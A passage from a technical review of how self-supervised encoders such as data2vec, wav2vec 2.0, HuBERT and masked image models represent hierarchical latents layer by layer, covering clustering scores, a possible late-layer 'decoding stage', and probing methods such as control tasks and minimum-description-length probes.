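| Way up | Level-2 latents | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Turning point | Level-3 latents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Way down | Level-2 latents | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Way down | Level-1 latents | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | Tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a late layer represents the level-2 latents again, C₃ drops because a level-3 swap redraws exactly those latents, so the layer is no longer invariant to it. C₂ drops one layer later, and C₁ drops only when the tokens return. C₃ therefore has the narrowest peak when plotted against depth, and C₁ has the widest. A layer that represents a given level has the same scores whether the network is building up to higher levels or returning to lower ones, so we can identify a decoding stage only from how the scores change across layers.

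No real encoder could behave exactly like this, because a layer that contains only level-3 latents has lost the information about which expansions were chosen below them. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) explains the general rule, the data processing inequality. If each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, later layers can't contain more information about the input than earlier ones. This applies to the data2vec encoder. If low-level features return in its late layers, the middle layers must have kept that information, perhaps as a small part of their variance, and the return would be an increase in its share of the representation.

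Such a change could also occur without step-by-step decoding, if the late blocks only strengthened each position's record of its own tokens. All three scores would then fall by about the same factor, whereas in step-by-step decoding C₃ would fall first and C₁ last. To illustrate the first case, suppose a layer has scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the next block adds a separate code for the particular pair of tokens, with as much variance as everything already there. Synonym swaps and generic swaps move the added part equally far, so the scores fall to about 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2.

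### What the data2vec scores show

Korchinski and colleagues write that deeper layers cluster low-level latents more strongly, "up to layer 2", which is the third block if they count blocks from zero. They say this inversion resembles an encoder-decoder, a network that condenses its input and then expands it again.

Stronger clustering of low-level synonyms is not in itself a return to low-level detail. When C₁ rises, the choice of tokens accounts for less of the layer's variance, so the layer has become more abstract. The rise up to layer 2 therefore belongs to the way up, and the evidence for an inversion would have to come from the later blocks. The sentence is compatible with several patterns there:

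- The scores may level off after the third block, because the encoder keeps the latents it has formed. In that case there is no decoding stage.
- C₁ may peak at the third block and then fall, which would mean that token detail takes up a growing share of the later vectors.
- "Layer 2" may be a slip for "level 2". The late blocks would then cluster levels 1 and 2 more strongly, and C₃ might fall at the same time. This would be the closest match to the start of a decoding stage.

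Korchinski and colleagues plot the scores for each layer without printing the values, and their wording alone doesn't make clear which pattern they mean. A peak at the third block is somewhat more likely, partly because they describe clustering "throughout the middle layers", which suggests that it is weaker towards the end. The third block is also where level 3 first appears, so an encoder with a decoding stage would naturally start returning to low-level features there. But a peak in C₁ could also come from a stronger record of the tokens, so we would still need to know the order in which C₁ and C₃ fall.

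### A clearer case in U-Nets

Korchinski and colleagues compare the inversion to U-Nets, for which there is better evidence. A U-Net is a convolutional network with an encoder and a decoder. With s = 2, each encoder layer merges neighbouring positions in pairs, so 16 positions become 8, then 4, 2 and 1. The decoder goes from 1 position back to 16. Skip connections pass the output of each encoder layer directly to the decoder layer with the same number of positions.

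Favero and colleagues used such networks for their diffusion models. They replaced some tokens in RHM strings with random ones, at 1,000 noise levels, and trained the network to predict the original token at every position. They measured each layer's relative sensitivity to synonym swaps, which corresponds to 1 − C, for different numbers of training strings.

As the number of training strings grew, the encoder layers became insensitive to synonym swaps at one level after another, and deeper layers became insensitive to swaps at higher levels. In the decoder, the sensitivity returned layer by layer towards the output. Favero and colleagues conclude that the decoder expands the latents into their lower-level symbols.

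They also checked how often the generated strings broke the grammar's rules at each level. The network needed about as many training strings to begin obeying a level's rules as it did to become insensitive to synonyms one level below. This makes sense in the small grammar, where the level-2 rules determine which level-1 latents can stand side by side, such as AB but not CB. A network that treats 00 and 12 as unrelated has to learn separately what can follow each. Once it represents both as A, it can apply the rule to either pair.

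The result may not carry over to data2vec, because the U-Net's design and task almost force a return to low-level features. Its narrowest layer has a single position, but its output needs a prediction for each of the 16 tokens. When noise is low, most input tokens are still correct, so the right output depends on exactly which tokens the network received. The skip connections can supply detail lost in the narrow middle. Later layers of a U-Net can therefore contain more information about the input than earlier ones, as *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* points out.

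data2vec has no built-in decoder and no long skip connections. Baevski and colleagues used a standard Transformer, in which every block has the same number of positions and the only connections that bypass any computation are the short ones within each block. The loss covers only masked positions, so it doesn't directly reward the encoder for reproducing tokens it has received.

Still, the encoder could contain a decoding stage because the model has no separate decoder. A single linear layer turns the output of block 8 into the prediction, so any further work needed to get from high-level latents to a prediction has to happen within the encoder's eight blocks.

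### Why masked prediction may need a way down

The late layers could be doing something similar to belief propagation, the exact algorithm that Garnier-Brun and colleagues used for comparison. This algorithm first passes information from the tokens up to the root and then back down. It also works on partly masked RHM strings, as *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) explains.

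Suppose the second and fourth tokens of a string from the small grammar are masked, leaving only 1 in the first place and 2 in the third. On the way up the tree, the left-hand pair could be 12 from A or 11 from C, and the right-hand pair could be 20 from B or 22 from C. Each of these expansions has probability 1/2 given its parent. CB never occurs, so the possible pairs of parents at the root are AB and AC, both from r1, and CC, from r3. These three are equally likely, so the root is r1 with probability 2/3 and r3 with probability 1/3.

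On the way down, the left-hand parent is A in two of the three cases and C in the other, so the second token is 2 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The left-hand pair alone would give each value probability 1/2, so the improvement comes from information passed up one branch and down the other.

The downward pass also requires results from the upward pass. To send the left-hand pair information about its surroundings, the algorithm combines the root's rules with the evidence from the right-hand pair. It must leave out the left-hand pair's own evidence, which would otherwise count twice. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, noted the similarity to a U-Net, whose skip connections let the decoder combine information from both directions.

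*U-Nets as Belief Propagation* (Mei, 2025) works out this correspondence mathematically for a class of tree models with noisy tokens. The encoder computes the messages that travel from the leaves to the root, and the decoder computes the messages back to the leaves. Each skip connection brings back a node's earlier message, and the decoder subtracts it from the information at the parent to avoid counting it twice. Mei proved that the best-fitting network of this form comes close to the exact denoiser given enough training examples. The number required grows at most as a power of the number of tokens, though the power in the proof is large.

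The theorem doesn't cover the RHM. It assumes that the children of a symbol are independent once the parent is known, but in the small grammar A produces 00 or 12 and never 02. It also requires every combination of parent and child to have a positive probability, while in the RHM many combinations never occur. The proof is about the best-fitting network and doesn't show that gradient descent finds that network. Mei left checking what the layers of trained U-Nets compute to future work. The sensitivity measurements by Favero and colleagues are partial evidence that trained U-Nets do something similar on the RHM, because both halves of the network show the expected pattern.

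A Transformer could in principle store both kinds of message in the same vector, since each block adds to what is already there. If it moved down one level per block, it could use blocks 4 to 6 to go from level 3 back to the tokens, with two blocks left.

But it could also find the exact answer without going back down the tree. A masked position can keep a table with an entry for each pair of possible token and possible ancestor, and update it on the way up. In the example, the table at the second position starts with equal weights for "token 2, parent A" and "token 1, parent C". At the root, "token 2, root r1" gets twice the weight of "token 1, root r3", because A can have B or C on its right, while C can only have another C. This gives the final probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. With v = 16, the table would need 256 entries, which fit easily into a vector of 2,048 numbers.

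The exact four-layer Transformer that Garnier-Brun and colleagues built by hand has no extra layers for returning to low-level features either. Masked prediction therefore makes a decoding stage plausible but doesn't require one.

### How the target could produce the same pattern

The way data2vec forms its target could also bring low-level features into the late layers. Under assumption A1, the average of the teacher's blocks 5 to 8 contains traces of the token and of its ancestors at levels 1 to 3. Since only a linear layer follows block 8, the student's last vector at a masked position must contain a prediction of all these parts. In the example above, the token part of the best prediction is B₀ multiplied by the list (0, 1/3, 2/3).

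If the student's late blocks learn to produce low-level content, the teacher's late blocks will probably come to produce it too, and it then becomes part of the targets later in training. This loop could keep tokens and level-1 latents in the upper half of the network, even though the loss never directly requires predicting a token.

The effect on the scores could look like an inversion. Suppose a late layer contains four separate codes of equal variance, one for the token and one for each of its ancestors at levels 1, 2 and 3. A level-1 swap changes only the token's code, so C₁ is about 0.75. By the same reasoning, C₂ is about 0.5 and C₃ about 0.25. In a middle layer with the same codes but almost no trace of the token, the scores would be about 1, 0.67 and 0.33. All three would therefore fall by a quarter from the middle layer to the late one, even though the late layer had only given more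 weight to the token and had not expanded any latent into its parts.

The published probes don't test this explanation. Korchinski and colleagues probed the target for levels 2 to 4, but the explanation depends mainly on the token and level 1. They also probed the average of four blocks, which can't show how the content changes from one block to the next.

Layer-by-layer scores for the Transformer trained with masked language modelling would be a useful comparison. Its linear output layer needs only the probabilities of the masked token, so its late blocks could lose the high-level latents, whereas data2vec's late blocks still have to predict them. If a return to low-level features comes from having to predict tokens, it should be stronger with masked language modelling.

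### A measurement that would decide the question

The most direct test would be to train probes for the token and the level-1 latent on each of the eight blocks, separately at masked and unmasked positions. Probes for levels 2 and 3 would make the results easier to interpret. Masked and unmasked positions need separate probes because only 2.4 of the 16 tokens are masked on average, so a result that combined them would mostly reflect the unmasked ones. If the published clustering scores come from complete strings, they don't cover masked positions.

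At an unmasked position, the vector contains the token from the start. If a linear probe can read the token equally well after every block, the encoder never lost it, and any fall in the clustering scores reflects a change in how strongly the vector represents the token relative to other features. If the probe's accuracy drops in the middle blocks and later recovers, the encoder has made the token readable again. It may have retrieved the token from another position through attention, or kept it in the same vector in a form that a linear probe can't use.

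At a masked position, the vector contains no information about the token at first, so anything a probe reads there must come from the context. Belief propagation gives the highest accuracy any probe could reach, which matters because even a perfect encoder often can't be sure of a masked token. In the data2vec language, a visible token fits about six of the 96 legal pairs, so a guess based only on the other token in the pair would be right about 17% of the time.

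If the encoder goes back down the tree, probe accuracy at masked positions should reach its maximum first for level 3, then for level 2, level 1 and finally the token. If the encoder instead updates a table on the way up, accuracy for the token should reach its maximum as soon as the information from level 3 arrives, and the remaining blocks should add little.

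## Whether speech, image and text encoders show the same pattern

The evidence that later layers return to low-level features is clearer for encoders trained on natural data than for data2vec trained on the artificial language. Most of the measurements come from speech, where researchers have also examined data2vec. The order in which levels appear is harder to compare because nobody knows the hidden symbols behind a recording, a photograph or a sentence, so researchers have to use labels instead.

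### Labels in place of known latents

| Data | Lowest level | Levels in between | Highest level measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | frames of about 20 milliseconds | phones, words | word meaning |
| Text | tokens | neighbouring words, syntactic role | word meaning |
| Images | patches of pixels | seldom labelled | object class |

Phones are individual speech sounds, such as the three in "cat". Software can align a recording with its transcript to determine which phone and word each frame belongs to. Labels for grammar and meaning are cruder. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, took them from text corpora in which every word is tagged. For example, the grammatical label for "light" is a list of 45 numbers, including 52% for how often it is a common noun and 41% for how often it is an adjective.

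Pasad used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare such labels with each layer's vectors. CCA finds a weighted sum of the layer's numbers and a weighted sum of the label's numbers that are as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations into a score of at most 1. In the version Pasad preferred, the average gives more weight to sums that account for more of the data. The score therefore depends on a feature's share of the variance more than a linear probe's result does, but less than the clustering score does.

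The layer numbers in these studies aren't directly comparable with those in the grammar experiment. These studies mostly report the layer where a feature is strongest, while the grammar experiment reports the layer where synonyms first cluster, which may be much earlier.

### data2vec on speech

Pasad measured data2vec speech encoders with 12 and 24 layers on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, using about 7,000 segments for 39 phones and another 7,000 for 500 words. In successive layers, the vectors become less similar to the low-level sound features that enter the first Transformer layer, then more similar, then less similar again at the very end. In an untrained network, the vectors hardly change from layer to layer, so the pattern comes from training.

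Phone content peaks twice, first at the lowest layer that contributes to the teacher's target and again near the top. Word content also peaks twice, each time a couple of layers higher than phone content. As in the grammar results, smaller units come before larger ones. But in the grammar experiment, all three levels that the network could learn had appeared by block 3, below the lowest block in the target (block 5). In speech, the range of layers in the target seems to influence where phone content is concentrated.

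Whether phones show two peaks also depends on the measurement tool. When Pasad repeated the measurement on the 12-layer model, every version of CCA showed both peaks, and a linear classifier stayed accurate through the middle and late layers. Three other tools showed a single peak at layer 4 and a steady decline after it. One of these clusters the vectors and checks how well the clusters match the phones. Phones probably remain readable in the later layers but account for less of the distance between vectors, as in the constructed example where a probe and the clustering score disagreed. A linear classifier could also identify words almost perfectly from most layers of data2vec. No other tool showed this, and Pasad did not explain it.

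A change of speaker is a rough natural counterpart to the synonym swap, because different speakers can say the same words. In *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024), a linear classifier distinguished 100 speakers best from layer 3 of a 24-layer data2vec encoder. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) reports that phones, the individual sounds of speech, were most readable in data2vec's late middle layers, and that speakers were harder to tell apart in its later layers than in an untrained network. Training thus made speaker identity, which doesn't affect the words, less accessible and phones more accessible, much as the grammar encoder suppresses the choice of synonym.

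### Whether each level gets its own layers

Among speech encoders, wav2vec 2.0 shows the clearest sequence of levels. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) examined a 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. They tested each layer for information about phones and words by clustering its vectors, and for information about meaning by measuring the vectors' CCA similarity to word vectors learned from text.

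| Feature | Layers where it is strongest |
|---|---|
| Phones | 11, and again 18–19 |
| Words | 12–18 |
| Word meaning | 14–16 |

Phone content dips around layers 13 to 17, where word content is high, and then recovers. Among the speech results, this is the closest match to the inversion that Korchinski and colleagues describe, because late layers regain a lower-level feature that had weakened in the middle layers. A network of the same size trained on only 960 hours did not show the dip, which suggests that it comes from the larger amount of training data rather than the size of the network.

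In other speech encoders the levels overlap more. Pasad found that grammatical role and meaning were both strongest in the same middle layers of the 12-layer models, while pronunciation was strongest in lower layers. Earlier studies of BERT had found that different layers were best for parts of speech, phrases and named entities. Pasad suggests that speech encoders need most of their layers to work out the sounds, whereas text encoders start from pieces of words. The larger speech encoders, which have more layers, did show a narrower peak for meaning than for grammar.

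These results show nothing like the one-block-per-level pattern of the grammar experiment, possibly because the levels in natural data aren't cleanly separated. A word can consist of a single phone, and phones vary in length, so the network can identify some words at earlier layers than others. Averaging over thousands of words would then produce broad plateaus even if each word becomes readable at a specific layer.

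### How the training target shapes the late layers

wav2vec 2.0 learns by picking out the low-level sound features of a masked segment from a set of wrong alternatives. Its late layers become more similar to the input again, and Pasad and colleagues called this course "autoencoder-style", after networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. Encoders with other targets behave differently.

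| Encoder | What it learns to predict | Similarity to the input in late layers | Phone content in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | low-level sound features | rises clearly | falls |
| HuBERT | cluster labels taken from a middle layer | rises slightly | stays high |
| data2vec | average of the teacher's top layers | rises, then falls | second peak |
| Whisper | the written transcript | keeps falling | falls slightly |

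These encoders also differ in their loss functions and training data, so the table alone can't isolate the effect of the target. HuBERT allows a better comparison because its target changes between training rounds. The cluster labels come from simple acoustic measurements in the first round and from a middle layer of the network in later rounds. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) report in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* that phone content peaks at a lower layer after the first round than after later ones. The form of the loss stays the same across rounds, so the target is the most likely cause.

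Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, give a more recent picture of the same difference. They trained linear probes to identify the phone from a single frame of 12-layer encoders, with the following accuracies:

| Layer | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 1 | 46% | 51% |
| 1 | 70% | 72% |
| 3 | 75% | 78% |
| 5 | 82% | 83% |
| 7 | 85% | 84% |
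| 9 | 86% | 85% |
| 10 | 87% | 84% |
| 11 | 87% | 74% |
| 12 | 87% | 74% |

wav2vec 2.0 is nearly flat from layer 5 to layer 10 and drops by ten points at the end, while HuBERT has no such drop. On such a plateau, the exact position of the peak means little. This may be why the 2021 study placed it at layers 6 and 7 of the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, whereas *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) places it at layers 9 to 11 of three 12-layer encoders, including wav2vec 2.0. The later study used noisy recordings and a probe with several layers.

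The contrast between the encoders also appears in a test that needs no classifier. *[b] = [d]* (2026) tests whether the vector for "b" is close to the vector for "d" minus the one for "t" plus the one for "p". Such analogies held in 94% of cases in HuBERT's last layer. In wav2vec 2.0 they held most often in the middle layer, at 61%. With a standard set of acoustic features, they held in 19% of cases.

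Most of these measurements use complete recordings, although the encoders learned to make predictions at masked positions. Pasad and colleagues (2021) found that with complete recordings, at least one of the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 usually broke the trend of the layers below. This irregularity disappeared when they masked parts of the recording and examined only the masked segments. The last two layers then contained more phone and word content than with complete recordings, and all other layers contained less. One would expect this if the last layers mainly assemble predictions for masked positions.

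### Text encoders that rebuild the token

The comparison that best isolates the training objective is between text models. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer Transformers for masked language modelling, next-word prediction and translation. All had the same architecture and initial weights, and learned from the same 5.8 million English sentences, with German translations added for the translation task.

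They then estimated how much information each layer's vector contains about the token at its position. They collected the vectors for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters and computed how much information a vector's cluster gives about its token. This information decreased from layer to layer in the next-word model, but only a little in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it decreased at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

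A test with nearest neighbours gave nearly the same curves. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of easily confused words, such as "are" and "was" for "is", and checked how often the nearest vectors belonged to the same word. In the masked model, adjacent words mattered most around layer 2. Towards the top, a word's syntactic role mattered less and the identity of the token became important again.

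This could mean that the late layers recover the input token or that they predict the output token, which are the same in ordinary text. Voita and colleagues separated the two by looking at positions where they had replaced the original token with a random one. At these positions, information about the random token kept decreasing, while information about the original token, which the model had to predict, increased. The top layers were therefore predicting the output rather than recovering the input.

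The result supports the view that late layers return to low-level features when the training target is low-level. The token is only one component of data2vec's target, so its late layers should show a weaker return. The rise and final fall in similarity to the input that Pasad measured in speech would be consistent with this, although speech and text encoders differ in many other ways. The same replacement test would also work on the artificial language, where the correct token is always known.

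A cluster-based estimate depends heavily on the largest differences between vectors. The dip in the masked model's middle layers may therefore mean that those vectors differ mainly by context and that the token can still be read from them.

### Image encoders

For images, the usual high-level label is the object class. In *MIM-Refiner*, Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2024) studied encoders trained to fill in masked parts of pictures from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. They used k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classification, which assigns each picture the class of the labelled pictures with the most similar vectors. Like the clustering score, k-NN accuracy depends on distances between vectors.

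Alkin and colleagues present their detailed results for the masked autoencoder (MAE), which predicts pixels. They compared each block's effect on k-NN accuracy with its effect on how well the pixels could be reconstructed:

- Early blocks improve both.
- Middle blocks improve k-NN accuracy a great deal and reconstruction only slightly.
- Late blocks improve reconstruction faster, while k-NN accuracy falls.

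They report that other masked-image encoders follow the same pattern, and they attribute it to the models' very small decoders, which leave the last blocks of the large encoder to do part of the decoding. That would apply even more to the grammar encoder, which has only a linear layer after its last block. But a small decoder can't be the whole explanation, because features also deteriorate in the late blocks of CrossMAE, a variant that can use a deeper decoder.

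data2vec 2.0 predicts the teacher's vectors instead of pixels, yet distances in its last block reflect the object class even less than in MAE:

| Encoder of the same size | Linear probe | k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 77.5% | 60.6% |
| data2vec 2.0 | 78.2% | 51.8% |
| iBOT | 81.1% | 78.0% |

iBOT combines masked prediction with an objective that gives different views of the same picture similar vectors. In a larger data2vec 2.0 encoder, linear-probe accuracy rises to 80.4% while k-NN accuracy falls to 48.0%. The class is thus fairly easy to read with labels but has a limited influence on distances. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since the linear probe could also use the three blocks before the last, while k-NN used only the last one.

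MIM-Refiner continues training with an objective that pulls each picture towards its nearest neighbour and pushes it away from other pictures. Alkin and colleagues applied this objective to several late blocks at once, including those with the best features. After a few passes through the data, the k-NN accuracy of the smaller data2vec 2.0 encoder rose from 51.8% to 81.0%. Applying the objective only to the last block gave 80.2%, so most of the gain came from the objective itself rather than from using the intermediate blocks. For the larger encoder, the intermediate blocks added 1.6 points.

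The rise and fall of class information is only loosely comparable with the grammar's levels, because object classes form a taxonomic hierarchy, while the grammar forms a compositional one. The k-NN accuracy for classes can't show whether an image encoder represents an eye before it represents a face. To test how the encoder assembles parts, researchers would need labels for object parts and a way to swap one version of a part for another.

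### Why dictionary synonyms are a different test

In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) ran the natural-language test that most resembles synonym clustering. They studied six speech encoders, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in two sizes each, but not data2vec. For each spoken word, they compared the vectors of synonyms with those of near-homophones, words that sound similar, such as "bread" and "braids".

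Choi and colleagues took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. To find near-homophones, they counted the phones they had to change, add or remove to turn one word into another, and divided by the length of the longer word. They accepted pairs that scored 0.4 or less, as only about one in a thousand random pairs do. They cut 10,000 spoken words out of LibriSpeech recordings, ran each one through the encoder on its own and averaged its frames. They compared these averages by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and subtracted the similarity of random pairs. They repeated this five times with new samples.

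In every layer of all six encoders, near-homophones were more similar than synonyms. Synonyms were still closer to each other than random words were, so a score that compared synonyms only with unrelated words would be positive, as it is for data2vec on the grammar. The clustering score does not compare synonyms with look-alikes. In the small grammar, 00 and 12 are synonyms, while 00 and 01 share a token but have different parents. In a layer that represents only the level-1 latents, 00 coincides with 12 but not with 01. By distance, none of the speech encoders came close to this for dictionary synonyms.

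Huo and Dunbar object that cosine similarity can miss information that a layer represents well. If meaning occupies a few directions and sound occupies many, sound will dominate the comparison. They therefore tested words after removing sound from the vectors, by estimating each phone's average effect and subtracting it. In the middle layers, this reduced the share of frames in which a linear probe correctly identified the phone from about 85% to about 28%. Always guessing the most common phone would be right in 11.6% of frames.

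Another linear probe identified which of 8,217 words a single frame came from. Even after Huo and Dunbar removed the phone information, its accuracy peaked at a little over 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. When they instead removed information about groups of three phones, accuracy for words of three to six phones dropped substantially but stayed well above that of guessing from word length or from the three phones. These layers therefore spread information about the whole word to its individual frames, much as a grammar encoder can make a high-level latent readable at each token below it. This doesn't show that the encoders represent meaning, because the probe only identified words.

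Even with a perfect measure of meaning, this test would differ from the one on the grammar. Grammar synonyms have exactly the same context vector, so exchanging them changes no probability elsewhere in the string. Dictionary synonyms rarely meet this condition. WordNet lists "study" in 16 groups, whereas every tuple in the grammar has only one parent. One of those groups also contains "learn", "read" and "take", and few sentences allow all four. Choi and colleagues also presented each word without its sentence, so the encoder could not tell which sense was meant.

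Merging words with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy", would do little to help a speech encoder with its training task. HuBERT's masks cover at least 200 milliseconds, or about three phones of average length. The surrounding sounds and the identity of the word help predict the masked phones. "Dog" and "puppy" may suggest similar topics, but they lead to different predictions when part of the word itself is masked. By the logic of context vectors, an encoder that mostly predicts nearby sounds should represent the two words differently.

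The steps of the natural hierarchy also differ in how many synonyms they involve. Most words have only one or a few standard pronunciations, so there is little to merge between phones and words. There is much more to merge between sounds and phones, because every speaker produces a given phone differently. Recordings of the same word by different people are therefore a better counterpart to grammar synonyms than "dog" and "puppy". Choi and colleagues included pairs of recordings of the same word, but only as an upper limit for the other similarities. They found that information about the speaker decreased in the later layers of all six encoders. However, two recordings of a word resemble each other acoustically, whereas synonyms in the grammar have no systematic resemblance.

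### Which layers serve later tasks best

If late layers specialise in the training target, other tasks should work better with earlier ones. Pasad and colleagues (2022) tested this for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT by training small models on the frozen vectors of one layer at a time. The tasks included phone recognition, speech recognition and determining what a speaker wants. The best layer was always below the top two. In three of the four encoders, the best layer alone gave a 4 to 9% relative improvement in speech recognition over a learned weighted sum of all layers.

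The word-content score was a good guide to which layer performed best. Its rank correlation with task performance, averaged over ten combinations of encoder and task, was 0.90. The weights that a model learns when it can combine all layers had a lower correlation, 0.66.

The late layers can adapt when there is enough labelled data to retrain the whole encoder, but with little data their initial weights matter. In the 2021 study, Pasad and colleagues replaced the weights of the top three layers of the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 with random ones before fine-tuning it on ten minutes of transcribed speech. This lowered the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours of speech, resetting one layer lowered it only from 11.3% to 10.9%.

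data2vec fits this picture less well. Across its layers, the CCA score for phones is a poor predictor of how well a small model can recognise phones, although the score works well for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Pasad suspects that data2vec doesn't concentrate phone information in the corresponding frames as much as the other two do. A layer that appears to contain little about a phone may then hold the information at neighbouring positions, where a model that processes the whole recording can still find it.

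A model can also use simpler information to succeed at a task that seems to require meaning. On Fluent Speech Commands, a collection of spoken commands such as requests to switch on a light, frozen speech encoders identify the speaker's intent with more than 99% accuracy. Choi and colleagues gave a decision tree only the number of times each word occurred, with no information about word order or meaning, and it reached 100%.

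## What a high score or an accurate probe does not show

The decision tree identified spoken commands from word counts without any information about meaning. A probe can also be accurate, or a clustering score high, for reasons other than the one a researcher has in mind. Critics of probing have described several such cases, mostly for English text. Many of these cases are easier to check in the artificial language because its rules are random and the experimenter knows all of them.

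### Probes that learn the task themselves

With enough labelled examples, a flexible probe can learn a task from any vectors that identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a second task that only memorisation can solve. They gave each English word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. They then trained the same kind of probe on the real and the random tags. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a text encoder from 2018:

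| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points better on random ones. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6%), but more selective (31.4). On an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, it is almost as accurate (96.3%), but its selectivity is only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer, and even more so those on the untrained network, rely on recognising individual words.

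Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that random tags are an unnatural comparison. In the control task "love" always has the same tag, while in English it can be a noun or a verb. This objection doesn't apply to the grammar. A control task for level 1 would assign the 96 legal pairs at random to 16 made-up parents, six to each. The real rules come from the same kind of random draw, so both groupings are equally hard to memorise.

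If a layer stores only the real parent, a probe can reach 100% on the real grouping but only about 27% on a made-up one, because it can't distinguish the six pairs that share a parent. If the layer stores a separate code for each pair, the probe can reach 100% on both. Predicting the root is already a control task of this kind, because a probe can learn which top-level pairs share a root only from its labels.

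However, low selectivity doesn't rule out clustering. Suppose a layer encodes the parent strongly and the particular pair weakly, as in the earlier example where the probe and score disagreed. A well-trained probe can reach 100% on both groupings, even though the layer clearly encodes the real one more strongly.

### Counting the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the layer's vectors, and count the bits needed to transmit the labels. One version works as follows:

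1. The sender transmits the labels of the first 0.1% of the examples without any compression. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Sender and receiver train identical probes on these examples.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe assigned probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Both retrain their probes on everything sent so far and continue with larger blocks.

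Code length is the total number of bits needed to transmit the tags, and it is small if a few examples are enough to learn the rule. On ELMo's word vectors, below the layers that take in context, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones took 173. In a related comparison, a trained first layer gave 97.8% accuracy and a code length of 192 kilobits, while an untrained one gave 95.7% and 294 kilobits. Voita and Titov also found that the random seed could change which layer had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

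For the grammar, an idealised probe would learn what a code means from one example, so each new code takes 4 bits (log₂ 16) and later labels for that code take none. The probe needs about 16 × 4 = 64 bits for a layer with one code per parent, and about 96 × 4 = 384 bits for a layer with a separate code for each pair. The final accuracy is 100% in both cases, but only the first layer has grouped the synonyms.

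Control tasks can also lead to the wrong conclusion about a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that steers a language model with a learned prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although another test had ranked it the most selective probe. Researchers still use both control tasks and description-length probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the former as a baseline, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the latter.

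*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more recent variant that controls for position. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Insertion succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

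Position gives a probe an advantage in the small grammar too. Always guessing the most common level-1 symbol gives 42% accuracy, while guessing the most common symbol for each position, B on the left and C on the right, gives 50%.

### Why "first appears" does not mean "first present"

A layer can't contain more information about a hidden symbol than the input does. Pimentel and colleagues used this rule to argue against the usual reading of probes. If an encoder never gives two sentences exactly the same vectors, one can in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. Every layer then contains as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would do equally well on every layer, so we could learn something about the language from its score, but nothing about the encoder.

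In experiments by Pimentel and colleagues, multilingual BERT provided more information about parts of speech than fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was at most about 12%. They recommend estimating information with the most accurate probe available. They accept that information may be easier to extract from some layers than from others, but note that researchers had hardly begun to define ease of extraction precisely.

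The token vectors of an RHM string already determine all its latents, so a later layer that merges synonyms perfectly loses information about the tokens without gaining any about the latents. This applies to the vectors at all positions taken together. A single position can still gain information from other positions through attention, which is why the single-position ancestor probes of Garnier-Brun and colleagues are informative.

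For a probe that takes in several positions, the layer where a latent first appears depends on the probe's size. Suppose an encoder for the data2vec language forms exactly one level per block, and a probe receives the vectors of all positions below one latent. Each hidden unit of the probe can detect one legal group of symbols. Then 96 units are enough to go up one level, and 3,456 are enough to go up two. If a linear probe can't combine the symbols by itself, the latents become readable at these points:

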